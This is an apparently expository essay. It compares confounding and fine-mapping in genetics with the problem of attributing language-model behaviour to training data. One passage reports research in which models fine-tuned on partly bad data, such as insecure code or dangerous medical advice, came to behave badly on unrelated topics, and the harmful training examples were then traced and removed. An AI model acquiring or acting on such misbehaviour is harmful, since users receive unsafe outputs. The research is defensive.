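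LD score regression is mainly a diagnosis. A variant's LD score, ℓⱼ, is the sum of its squared correlations with the variants around it, which *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* describes as its degree of "friendliness". A friendly variant is more likely to be correlated with one that affects the trait. Ancestry differences, on the other hand, should affect friendly and unfriendly variants alike. For N people, M variants and heritability h², the expected chi-squared statistic of variant *j* is

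E[χ²ⱼ] = N h² ℓⱼ / M + N a + 1

The 1 is what chance alone produces. In the first term, each variant accounts for an average share h²/M of the trait's variance, and variant *j* picks up some of the share of every variant it is correlated with. The constant a measures confounding. In a study of 100,000 people and a million variants, with a heritability of 0.5 and no confounding, the expected statistic is 2 for a variant with an LD score of 20 and 6 for one with a score of 100. If a is 0.000002, both rise by 0.2. A plot of the expected statistics against LD scores then has the same slope but meets the vertical axis at 1.2 instead of 1.

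For systolic blood pressure, this intercept was 1.2254. The "attenuation ratio", which divides the intercept's excess over 1 by the average statistic's excess over 1, was 0.0884, so less than a tenth of the inflation looked like confounding. *Genome-wide analysis in over 1 million individuals of European ancestry* attributes the rest mainly to real polygenic effects, which genomic control can't distinguish from confounding.

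The intercept isn't a pure measure of confounding either. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* calculated the intercept for ordinary association results and for results from family data, which should be free of stratification. It was detectably above 1 for 29 traits in the ordinary results, but also for 15 in the family results. Possible reasons include undetected relatives in the sample and traits whose genetics don't fit the formula's assumptions.

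### The case for selection on height

By the 2010s these corrections were routine. McKeigue concluded in his lecture slides that the new statistical methods made family-based designs unnecessary. The study of height then showed how much confounding could remain after correction.

From 2012 onwards, several groups reported that natural selection had made northern Europeans taller. They calculated average polygenic scores for height in different populations and found that the scores rose from south to north, more steeply than random drift could explain. Most took their effect estimates from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 studies covering 253,288 people. Each study had corrected for principal components.

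Two teams repeated the analysis with data from UK Biobank, a health study of nearly 500,000 people. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) found no north-south gradient with any of four sets of estimates. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) found that the differences between populations were much smaller and that the order of the populations changed.

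GIANT and UK Biobank gave largely similar results for the genetics of height, and Sohail and colleagues put the genetic correlation between them at 0.94. But GIANT had small errors in the same direction, and these caused the trouble. Variants more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have estimated effects on height that were slightly too positive in GIANT, but not in UK Biobank.

A polygenic score adds up these errors. The difference in average score between two populations is the sum, over all variants, of 2βⱼ times the difference in frequency. Suppose a score uses 1,700 variants, as both teams' main scores did, and that at each variant one letter is 5 percentage points more common in the north and has its effect overestimated by 0.001 standard deviations. No one would notice such an error in a single variant, but across the whole score the errors would create a spurious difference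 of 0.17 standard deviations, or more than a centimetre of height. Random errors would mostly cancel out. This fits Sohail and colleagues' finding that the results were most consistent when they used only variants that passed the strict genome-wide threshold, and least consistent when they added many weaker ones.

A second line of evidence had seemed to confirm the first. It used a score that estimates how quickly each variant had recently become more common in Britain, based on the rare mutations around it. With GIANT's estimates, this score had a correlation of 0.078 with the strength of a variant's association with height, which across millions of variants gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵. With UK Biobank's estimates, the correlation was practically zero. Sohail and colleagues traced the GIANT correlation to geography. Genetic diversity is lower in northern Europe, which gives the score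 a north-south pattern that matches the bias in GIANT's estimates.

Berg and colleagues also ran the UK Biobank analysis on people of British ancestry with no correction for ancestry, and the signal of selection was still missing. When Sohail and colleagues used UK Biobank participants of all ancestries, again without correction, the bias seen in GIANT reappeared. So the improvement came mostly from studying a fairly uniform population, and less from better statistics. Even a mixed model left a faint signal when Berg and colleagues included everyone of European ancestry.

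A comparison between siblings should have caught the problem earlier, because ancestry shouldn't be able to bias it. Researchers had replicated the height signal with data from about 17,500 sibling pairs, but a software error in those published estimates had let the ancestry differences back in. The signal disappeared in the corrected estimates, released in 2018. The error was detectable before anyone found the bug, because the sibling estimates were correlated with the main axes of European ancestry.

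### The longevity genes that came from a chip

Confounding can also come from the laboratory. In 2010 Sebastiani and colleagues compared about 800 centenarians with younger controls and reported in *Science* that a model based on 150 genetic variants could identify people with exceptional longevity with 77% accuracy. Other geneticists soon noticed that the team had used more than one type of DNA chip, and that one type misread certain variants. That chip had been used more often for the centenarians' samples than for the controls', so its errors looked like associations between those variants and long life.

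The team retracted the paper in 2011 and published a corrected analysis the following year. The new model used 281 variants and, in an independent group, correctly classified about 60% of the very old and a similar share of the controls, where guessing would give 50%. In the bias formula, c is now the type of chip. The chip doesn't affect lifespan, but it affects the recorded genotype and is correlated with being a centenarian, which is enough to produce an association. Ancestry corrections aren't designed to detect this, because chip type is unrelated to ancestry. The usual protections are to process cases and controls together and to recheck the strongest hits with a different technology.

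### Why siblings help

Family studies use the random inheritance of DNA, which Benjamin and colleagues describe as two steps. A parent's paired chromosomes first swap stretches of DNA at random places, and then one chromosome of each pair goes into the egg or sperm. A person's ancestry affects which DNA letters the parents have, but not which of those letters the person inherits.

The transmission disequilibrium test uses this lottery. Researchers look at parents who carry one copy of a variant and have an affected child. If the variant has no link to the disease, about half of these parents should have passed it on to that child. If 65 of 100 did, the chi-squared statistic is (65 − 35)²/100 = 9, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. A mixed population can't by itself cause this excess, because each parent acts as their own control.

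Sibling studies compare children of the same parents. In its simplest form, the regression is

y₁ − y₂ = β(x₁ − x₂) + error

The parents' ancestry, their income and the street they live on are the same for both siblings, so they cancel in the difference. Comparing siblings reduces statistical power, though, because they share much of their DNA and x₁ − x₂ is often zero. Brandes and colleagues note a similar problem in studies of parents and children, where a family of three yields a single data point for three people's DNA.

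Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, pooled 178,086 siblings from 19 studies and compared within-family estimates with ordinary ones for 25 traits. The within-family estimates were smaller by about 10% for height, 19% for smoking, 22% for cognitive ability, 47% for years of education and 52% for age at first birth. For most molecular traits, such as LDL cholesterol, the two hardly differed. The bias was therefore largest for social outcomes, and treating the ordinary estimates for education as direct effects would have overstated those effects by nearly a factor of two.

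Stratification accounts for only part of that shrinkage. Parents' genes can affect a child through the home the parents create, even when the child doesn't inherit those genes. This effect is real, but it comes from the parents' genes rather than the child's, and comparing siblings removes it. People also tend to marry people like themselves, which makes variants for the same trait correlated even when they are on different chromosomes. One weakness of sibling designs is that siblings can influence each other.

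Howe and colleagues also found some within-family evidence for selection on height. The 2019 papers had shown that the earlier evidence was unsound, but not that the claim was false.

### Documents chosen by lot

In attribution, x now records whether a model trained on the document. By the bias formula, confounding requires some other influence on the model's behaviour that is correlated with x. Whether such a correlation exists depends on how the document came to be in some models' training sets and not others.

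Ilyas and colleagues drew a random half of the images for each of their models, so the covariance in the bias formula is zero on average, and each image's coefficient has no confounding to correct. This design separates effects even better than family studies in genetics do, because a random draw can separate any two images, however alike they are, whereas parents pass on neighbouring variants together. The halves were of fixed size, so including one image made the others slightly less likely to be included, but with 50,000 images that correlation is only −0.00002.

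Chance imbalances remain in any finite number of models. With 300,000 models, the accidental correlation between an image's presence in the training data and anything else about the models is typically around 0.002, and it shrinks as researchers train more models. The corrections geneticists make for ancestry are unnecessary here.

Attribution can still go wrong in the way the longevity study did. Suppose a team trains the models containing a certain dataset in January, upgrades its software, and trains the others in March. The dataset's coefficient then includes the effect of the upgrade. Drawing the subsets at random doesn't prevent this unless the team also assigns them to machines, software versions and evaluation dates without regard to their contents. Randomisation also protects only conclusions about whole documents, because a document's facts, style and source enter the training set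 together and random selection can't separate their effects.

### Gradient scores have no population

Population stratification is a pattern across individuals, so it has no counterpart in gradient scores from a single model. Errors in these scores usually come from approximation, and adding a covariate for ancestry would be meaningless.

Some corrections to gradient scores resemble principal component correction. For instance, TrackStar reduces the influence of question templates' wording, much as geneticists remove the leading directions of variation in their sample. But a document written in the template's style may really have made the reply more likely, so its high score can be accurate even if it is uninteresting, whereas the Gm haplotype's apparent protection against diabetes was mostly due to confounding. Calling TrackStar's adjustment a control for confounding would suggest that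 it makes the scores more causal, when its purpose is to make them more specific to the fact being traced.

### Regressions across released models

Thousands of language models are available for download, and comparing them is much cheaper than training new ones. Such a comparison resembles a GWAS more than any other kind of attribution does, because it studies a real population of models that differ in their training. Confounding is also most dangerous here, because developers chose the training data for their own reasons.

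Many released models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, and a shared base acts much like shared ancestry. For example, 100 models built on base A might average 70 on a test, while 100 built on base B average 50. If 90 of the first group and 10 of the second used a popular dataset that has no effect on the score, the models that used it would average 68 and the others 52, even though the difference within each group is zero. The base model confounds this comparison just as Pima heritage confounded the one for the Gm haplotype.

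Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, used a sample of 90 released models to choose training data, without needing to know what any of those models had trained on. They measured how well each model predicted text from tens of thousands of web domains, then selected the domains where better prediction went along with better scores on a benchmark.

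That convenience makes the causal interpretation weaker than in a GWAS. A person's DNA is fixed at conception, so a trait can't alter it, but a model's ability to predict medical websites is a result of training, just as its benchmark score is. Both may reflect a larger model, a better base or more data of every kind. An advantage that improves prediction everywhere would raise the correlations for all domains but might not change their ranking much. An advantage limited to one family of models could change the ranking more. Also, 90 related models provide less independent information than 90 unrelated ones would.

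Thrush and colleagues tested their correlations by training new models with 160 million parameters on the selected text. On all eight benchmarks they used, their selection beat a standard method that picks text resembling the target task. It also matched a hand-built classifier that was the best selector from an established data-selection competition. This is solid evidence that the correlations help to choose data, but it doesn't establish that the chosen domains explain why some of the original 90 models did better than others. Polygenic scores can likewise predict a trait usefully even when some of their weights come from confounding.

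Later work has adjusted for the base model explicitly. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1,500 models from a public leaderboard and treated the base model as a common cause of their scores on six benchmarks. The paper studies how abilities such as following instructions and mathematical reasoning depend on each other rather than attributing them to training data, but the same adjustment would remove the false effect in the example of bases A and B.

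Comparing only models fine-tuned from the same base wouldn't remove all confounding. Such models resemble siblings in that they share their early history. But siblings are useful to geneticists because chance decides which genetic variants each one inherits, whereas developers choose what data to add to a base model. A team with more money may buy better data and also tune its model more carefully, so the comparison would still mix up the effects of the data and the tuning.

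Researchers can sometimes remove a confounder by giving every model the same additional training, an option geneticists don't have with people's upbringing. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied why newer models outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of computing. They suspected that the newer models had seen more training data resembling the tests. When they fine-tuned all the models on the same task-related data before testing them, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

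### Before and after, within one run

Researchers can also look for causal effects inside a single training run if the developer has saved checkpoints and recorded the order of the data. Testing how well the model predicts a passage before and after training on it would not isolate the passage's effect, because the model is also learning from other text and its predictions would probably have improved anyway.

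Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, dealt with this by using difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. They compared the improvement on passages the model had just trained on with the improvement, over the same steps, on passages it never trained on:

effect = (change for trained passages) − (change for untrained passages)

Suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −3.0 to −2.7 for the trained passages, and from −3.1 to −3.0 for the others. The estimated effect of training is the difference between the two increases, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any constant difference between the two sets cancels out, so they needn't be equally easy to predict. The effect of a shared home cancels out in much the same way when siblings are compared.

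The method requires parallel trends, meaning that without the training step, both sets would have improved by the same amount. This is plausible when the data is in random order, but doubtful when developers save a particular kind of text for the end of the run, because the model may be improving on that kind of text faster or slower than on the rest. The trained passages must also be new to the model. If copies appeared earlier in training, the "before" measurement already includes some of their effect.

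Lesci and colleagues applied this method to Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints and a known data order. Larger models memorised more text and retained it for longer. How much a model memorised also depended on the learning rate and on when a passage appeared in training. These patterns were similar enough across model sizes that researchers could use small models to predict memorisation in larger ones.

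Unlike datamodels, this approach needs no retraining, and it measures effects in the actual model under study. Its estimates are narrower in scope, however, because they are averages over groups of passages and measure only how well a model predicts text it trained on. Tracing a reply about another subject back to those passages would require a comparison group that the passages did not affect but that would otherwise have changed in the same way as the reply.

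## Does a high-scoring document contain the cause, or something that occurs with it?

Suppose a model answers that Paris is the capital of France, and an attribution method gives a high score to a training sentence about Paris. The sentence may have supported the answer because it states the fact, because it mentions Paris, or because its wording resembles the question's. These properties entered the training set together, so even a perfectly accurate score for the sentence doesn't show which one mattered. Geneticists face the same difficulty with neighbouring variants. They needed eight years to get from the strongest obesity signal in the human genome to a plausible mechanism.

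### Why the top variant is often the wrong one

The variant with the smallest p-value in a region is called the lead variant. It may not be the causal variant, because variants correlated with the causal one also show an association (Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace, 2020, *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping*).

A little arithmetic shows how easily a neighbour can win. A variant's z-score is its estimated effect divided by the standard error. Let the causal variant have an expected z-score of μ, and let a neighbour with no effect of its own have a correlation of r with it. The neighbour's expected z-score is then rμ. The two scores share most of their sampling error, so their difference has a mean of μ(1 − r) and a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). The chance that the neighbour comes out ahead is

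Φ(−μ√((1 − r)/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 6, a little above the genome-wide threshold, and r = 0.95, the chance is 17%. With r = 0.99 it is 34%, and that is for a single neighbour, when a region may contain dozens. Four times as many participants would double μ and cut the 17% to 3%. But if the correlation is perfect, the two scores are identical and no sample is large enough to separate them.

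Fine-mapping replaces the single winner with probabilities. The standard Bayesian version assumes that a region contains exactly one causal variant. For each variant *j*, researchers calculate a Bayes factor, BFⱼ, which measures how much better the data fit an effect at that variant than no effect anywhere. If all the variants were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that *j* is the causal one is

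PPⱼ = BFⱼ / Σₖ BFₖ

Researchers then rank the variants by this probability and form the credible set by adding variants from the top until their total probability passes a threshold such as 95%. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, the 90% credible set contains the first three variants, and the lead variant has a 50% chance of being causal.

Hutchinson and colleagues simulated many such studies to check whether credible sets contain the causal variant as often as their totals imply. At the strengths of association that researchers usually fine-map, the sets contained it more often. In one example, a 90% set of eight variants had a 97% chance of containing the cause, and four variants would have been enough for 90%. This happens because researchers fine-map only regions with strong associations, where effects tend to be larger than the method assumes. In weak studies,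 the sets could contain the cause less often than their totals imply.

More data and better software don't always produce a clear answer. *Precision medicine for atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* used two current fine-mapping programs, SuSiE and FINEMAP, and found a variant with a probability above 0.95 of being causal in only some regions. According to *From GWAS Signals to Molecular Mechanisms*, sets of candidate variants can remain large where correlations extend over long stretches of DNA or where the participants' ancestry isn't diverse enough.

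### From 89 variants to two distant genes

The obesity signal lies inside the gene *FTO* ("fat mass and obesity-associated"). The signal covers 89 common variants, spread over about 47,000 DNA letters and strongly correlated in Europeans (r² of at least 0.8). None of them changes a protein, so they more likely affect how active some gene is, and that gene need not be *FTO*. Earlier studies had proposed several genes, in tissues ranging from the brain to the pancreas.

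In *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015) first used maps of DNA activity in 127 cell types to look for the relevant type of cell. They found an unusually long enhancer, a stretch of DNA that increases the activity of genes, in the precursors of fat cells. In laboratory tests, the version of this region linked to obesity was 2.4 times as active as the other version.

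Next they looked for the genes it controls. DNA folds inside the cell, so an enhancer can touch genes that are far away along the chromosome. Eight genes were close enough for this enhancer to touch. Two of them, *IRX3* and *IRX5*, were more active in fat-cell precursors from people with the risk version. The enhancer controls them from up to 1.2 million letters away. The difference in activity didn't show up in whole fat tissue, where precursors are a small minority of the cells.

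It was still unclear which variant was responsible. Claussnitzer and colleagues compared DNA across species and came to suspect rs1421085. Association data could not have singled it out, because it is perfectly correlated with the variant that had the strongest reported association. rs1421085 disrupts a sequence that has changed little in mammalian evolution, where a protein called ARID5B normally binds and represses the enhancer.

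They then used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to change this one letter in human cells without changing its neighbours. Changing the harmless T to the risk letter C doubled the activity of *IRX3* and *IRX5*, and changing it back restored the original level. In cells from a patient with the risk version, changing C to T increased heat production sevenfold, so the cells burned more energy instead of storing it as fat.

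This is strong evidence about what the letter does in those cells, but weaker evidence that it accounts for the whole association with body weight. Laber and Cox (2015), in *FTO obesity variant circuitry and adipocyte browning in humans*, asked whether other variants and tissues might also contribute, and later work gives some support for this. *Regulatory risk loci link disrupted androgen response to pathophysiology* lists three variants in the region, including rs1421085, that altered enhancer activity in laboratory tests, and *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry* describes evidence that both fat and brain play a role. The role of *FTO* itself is disputed. Laber and Cox pointed out that disabling the gene has a similar effect on fat tissue in mice, while *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* treats it as a bystander because studies found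 no link between the variants and the gene's activity. *FTO*, which contains the signal and was named after it, is therefore at best part of the explanation.

### A document is a bundle of properties

A training document corresponds to a stretch of DNA that people inherit as a block, and the document's properties correspond to the variants within it. An attribution score estimates the effect of the whole document. Concluding that a particular fact in the document supported the reply requires a further, observational inference, because documents that state the fact differ from others in many other ways.

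The formula for linkage disequilibrium has a close counterpart. Suppose that a document's score is the sum of contributions from its properties. If we compare the average score of documents that have property X with the average score of those that don't, we get

(contribution of X) + Σₖ (contribution of property *k*) × (difference in how common *k* is)

For example, suppose that stating the fact adds nothing to the score, while the phrase "the capital of" adds 4 points. If 80% of the sentences that state the fact use the phrase and 5% of the others do, the phrase adds an average of 3.2 points to the first group and 0.2 to the second. Stating the fact then appears to add 3 points.

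The match is exact in form if the contributions add up, but in text they may not. Attribution researchers have one clear advantage over human geneticists, because they can write or edit text to have almost any combination of properties and train a model on it. Most attribution studies haven't done this. Instead, someone reads the top documents and judges what they have in common.

### Removing a property and looking for it

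In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of whether influence functions identify documents with the right property. They chose a target property, such as a grammatical construction, then trained one model on all the training sentences and another on only those without the property. If only the first model mastered the construction, the removed sentences were probably the source of the ability. They then computed influence scores for the first model's training sentences and counted how many of the top ten for each query had the property.

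The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with up to 356 million parameters. Their training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. The grammatical tests used pairs of sentences that differ in a single respect, and the model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. There were four constructions:

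- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars", against "There are all cars".
- **Negative polarity words:** "I'm not playing anymore", against "I'm playing anymore".
- **Question words:** "Which girls ran?", against "Which ran girls?".
- **Reflexive pronouns:** "The boy hurt himself", against "The boy hurt herself".

To count as knowing a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, a model had to rank the right answer first under three wordings. Common Corpus contained few of the facts, so Sindlinger and colleagues also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They tested only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences. For each fact that the full model knew, they removed every sentence naming both entities, as well as sentences naming just one of them, unless that entity was very common.

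Each sentence's score was the difference between its influence on the correct test sentence, s⁺, and on the incorrect one, s⁻:

ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

The table gives results for the largest Common Corpus model and the Wikipedia model. Precision is the share of the top ten sentences that had the target property, averaged over queries that the full model got right and the other got wrong. Each figure is the best result from three methods: K-FAC, TrackStar and GradSim, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature.

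| Target property | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy after removal | Queries | Best top-ten precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 86% (K-FAC) |
| Negative polarity words | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 51% (K-FAC) |
| Question words | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 50% (K-FAC) |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 30% (K-FAC) |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 35% (TrackStar) |
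| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 26% (TrackStar) |

Even the low figures are far better than chance. The sentences removed for all the facts combined made up only 0.61% of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.2% of those in Wikipedia, so randomly chosen sentences would almost never state a given fact. Precision was generally higher for queries that the model had learned from the removed text than for others, which suggests that the scores partly track learning. But most of the top ten sentences for a fact didn't contain it.

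The choice of method mattered a lot for some constructions. On question words, K-FAC reached 50%, GradSim 37% and TrackStar 15%. GradSim was the weakest overall. Sindlinger and colleagues consider K-FAC the most consistent because it led on all four constructions and came close to TrackStar on facts.

### How far to trust the percentages

The labels behind these percentages are imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for question words found 62% of the sentences it should have, and 62% of those it selected were correct. Some sentences are therefore wrongly counted as hits or misses. The filter for quantifiers was better, finding 78% of the sentences it should have, with 93% of its selections correct.

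Some test items probably changed from right to wrong for reasons other than the removed text. In the Wikipedia experiment, 261 facts were known only to the full model, but another 158 were known only to the model with less relevant text. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing an entity can eliminate a wrong answer to another question. With Warsaw removed, for example, the model may correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also saw their data in different orders, which may have contributed. Since 158 facts changed in the unexpected direction, some of the 261 likely changed for similar reasons, and for those facts the removed sentences would be the wrong target for attribution.

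The results also depend on the test for whether a model has learned something. The main analysis compares total probabilities, which favour shorter sentences. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted for length, K-FAC's precision for reflexive pronouns rose from 30% to 46%, while its precision for negative polarity words fell from 51% to 28%, with only eight queries left. The ranking of the three methods stayed the same. All these results come from one random seed per data size, so they can't show how much the figures would vary if the models were retrained.

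The researchers used BM25 as a baseline. This standard keyword-search formula ranks documents higher when they share rare words with the query. It doesn't use the model, so it can't measure influence. Yet it scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, roughly matched the best influence method on question words, and did worse on everything else.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. "Himself" and "herself" differ by one word, so subtracting one search score from the other amounts to searching for "himself". The filter for this construction also matched word forms, so any sentence containing the word counted as a hit. For facts, BM25 did considerably better without the subtraction, which cancels everything except the answer. A search for "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is in Germany" finds sentences about France, whether or not they mention Paris.

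The influence methods' hits call for similar caution. For reflexive pronouns and question words, at least 96% of K-FAC's hits contained the same pronoun or question word as the query. The method may have found sentences that taught the model the grammar of reflexives, or sentences that made the word "himself" more likely. The word and the construction always occur together in this test, like perfectly correlated variants, so top-ten precision can't distinguish between these explanations.

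### What the other sentences contained

Most of the sentences without the target property were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might support "the boy hurt himself", since it also connects a male subject with a matching pronoun. For negative polarity words, some of the top sentences contained a negation without such a word, or such a word without a negation.

The pattern was more lopsided for facts. In the Wikipedia model, K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the fact's two entities in 66% of cases and both in 19%. A smaller share expressed the same relation between other entities or contained only a phrase like "capital of".

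Part of this was an artefact of scaling. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these named a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length, as TrackStar does, which favours short sentences. If each token contributed one unit to the gradient, in its own direction, a sentence of n tokens would have a gradient of length √n. After scaling, the part that belongs to the entity's name would be 1/√n, which is 0.5 in a fragment of four tokens and 0.2 in a sentence of 25, about the average length in the Wikipedia data. Real gradients are less tidy, but scaling them still favours short sentences.

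Scaling doesn't explain all of the 66%, and Sindlinger and colleagues argue that many partial matches may be real indirect evidence. A model can learn from sentences about Paris alone that Paris is a likely answer to questions about capitals. Consistent with this, they found that removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so much of what the model needed must have been elsewhere. They also cite concurrent work by Dai and colleagues, in which removing influential sentences without the target construction did more damage than removing random ones.

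The experiment can't answer this question for facts because the researchers' filter removed sentences that named both entities and, for less common entities, sentences that named only one. If a fact then disappeared, either kind of sentence could have been responsible. But the precision figure counts a sentence as a hit only if it names both entities, so some of the apparent errors may be sentences whose removal helped to erase the fact. Removing each kind separately would show whether influence functions had missed the cause or the researchers had defined a hit too narrowly.

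### Subtracting a near-identical query

The score ΔI itself helps separate properties that occur together. Most of what makes a training sentence relevant to "The boy hurt himself", such as the boy, the injury, the length and the style, also makes it relevant to "The boy hurt herself". Subtraction cancels this shared part, just as comparing siblings cancels the background they share.

The subtraction helped where the shared part was large. For reflexive pronouns and negative polarity words, K-FAC's precision was substantially higher with the subtraction than with the correct sentence alone. It made little difference for the other two constructions or for facts. One reason may be that there are many possible wrong answers. Subtracting the influence on "Paris is in Germany" removes what is specific to Germany, but few of the top sentences for the correct answer depended on that.

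The method isolates whatever differs between a query and a matching wrong version, so it only works if someone can write that wrong version. This is easy for a pronoun but much harder for a long reply that flatters the user, because a version without the flattery would probably differ in many other ways.

### Measuring a concept instead of the reply

Influence functions can explain any number that can be calculated smoothly from the model's parameters, and the probability of a particular reply is only the usual choice. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced it with a measure of how strongly the model represents a concept, such as "evil", while processing the query. Researchers can often find a direction v in a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, that corresponds to a concept. If a(x) is the activation on query x at some layer, the new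 target is

f = v · a(x)

and the rest of the influence formula stays the same. Training examples now score highly if they would strengthen the concept, even if they share no wording with the reply.

Kowal and colleagues give the example of a reply that encourages violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and privacy. To see what kinds of text had influenced it, they grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often label. Standard influence functions pointed to features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The concept version pointed to features for slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and these were active mainly in the harmful half of the training data.

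To check the rankings, they fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another language model judge the result. On all four datasets, the concept version reduced evil behaviour more than standard influence functions did, for about the same computing time.

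The advantage was less clear on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations in which roughly 2–3% of the examples are toxic. The best result came from a much simpler filter, which measures how far each example's activation points along v and doesn't use gradients. Training on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave a harmfulness score of 0.8 out of 100, against 2.3 for the full dataset, and the model followed instructions equally well. The filter was also about 20 times as fast. However, it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples did not resemble the behaviour they caused, as with a set of maths problems containing mistakes.

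Measuring a concept deals with properties of the *query* that the researcher doesn't care about, but it doesn't separate the properties of the training example. An example that strengthens the "evil" direction may do so through its opinions, its swearing or its subject. The direction itself can also mix several properties if the texts researchers used to find it had more than one thing in common.

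### Groups and sources

Another option is to attribute a behaviour to a group of documents, such as all the texts from one source, rather than to a single document. Geneticists do something similar when they report a region or a credible set instead of a single variant. The answer is less specific but may be easier to get right.

*From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tabular models, which make predictions from tables of data and learn mainly from artificial tasks. A program generated 5,000 such tasks and recorded how it made each one, including whether it added missing values, confounding or a "shortcut" (a misleading clue that happens to predict the answer). The sources were therefore known exactly, which is rarely possible with web text.

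Some of the scores did identify tasks that mattered. Bouadi and colleagues removed the 5% of tasks with the highest influence-function scores, retrained the model, and tested it on 22 real datasets. The model's average ROC-AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.013. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, so the effect of removing the high-scoring tasks is small but probably real.

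To connect behaviours with sources, they calculated an enrichment ratio:

(share of top-ranked tasks with the feature) / (share of all tasks with the feature)

For a behaviour that depended on shortcuts, TracIn was better than influence functions at finding shortcut tasks but somewhat worse at finding the ones that mattered most. Its top 5% contained shortcut tasks at 1.81 times their usual rate, against 1.60 for influence functions. But when Bouadi and colleagues removed each method's top-ranked shortcut tasks and compared the result with removing random shortcut tasks, the extra damage was 0.030 for influence functions and 0.023 for TracIn. Top-ten precision, as Sindlinger and colleagues measured it, also tests labels, so it could favour the wrong method in the same way.

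Correlated properties are a problem for sources too. The program often combined several features in one task, and Bouadi and colleagues acknowledge that enrichment alone can't show that any one of them caused the behaviour. Across whole rankings, the scores separated tasks with a relevant feature from the rest only slightly better than chance (ROC-AUC 0.55 to 0.62). However, scores were a little more consistent between training runs for sources than for individual tasks, with average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.85 for influence functions.

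### When a tie is the right answer

A credible set can contain several variants because the data don't favour any one of them strongly enough to rule out the others. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that ties are sometimes unavoidable in feature attribution, a related field that ranks a model's inputs by importance. A lender might use feature attribution to find out whether income or the ratio of debt to income affected a model's decisions more.

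The theorem involves three requirements for a ranking. A ranking is faithful if it reflects what a particular model relies on, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed, and complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order. When two inputs are closely correlated, one good model may rely more on income and another, equally good, more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking must then put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking must give the same order for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unordered, which makes it incomplete.

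When two inputs are interchangeable, their order of importance can flip in up to half of all retrainings. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the inputs can't be separated.

The theorem is about input features and doesn't carry over directly to training examples. Two identical documents have the same gradient in any given model, so an influence function always gives them the same score, and their ranking can't flip between models. The argument applies better to properties within documents. If nearly every sentence that states a fact also uses the same phrase, one training run could produce a model that relies on the phrase and another a model that relies on the fact. The property that caused the answer might then differ between the two models, even though both learned from the same sentences.

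## How many training examples does one behaviour depend on?

When geneticists began searching for the causes of complex traits, most expected to find a handful of genes with moderate effects. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) describes a 1999 study of autistic siblings that found nothing significant and concluded that autism must involve many places in the genome, perhaps 15 or more, which seemed a strikingly high number at the time. Geneticists have since found more than 12,000 associations with height, and Boyle and colleagues estimate that over 100,000 variants affect it. A language model's reply could similarly depend on one memorised document or on small contributions from millions of documents.

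### From 54 locations to 12,111 variants

Theory had long allowed for traits that depend on many genes. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that if many genes each have a small effect on a trait, inheritance produces the smooth, bell-shaped distribution seen in height. Plant and animal breeders used this "infinitesimal model" successfully, but they couldn't use it to work out how many genes there were.

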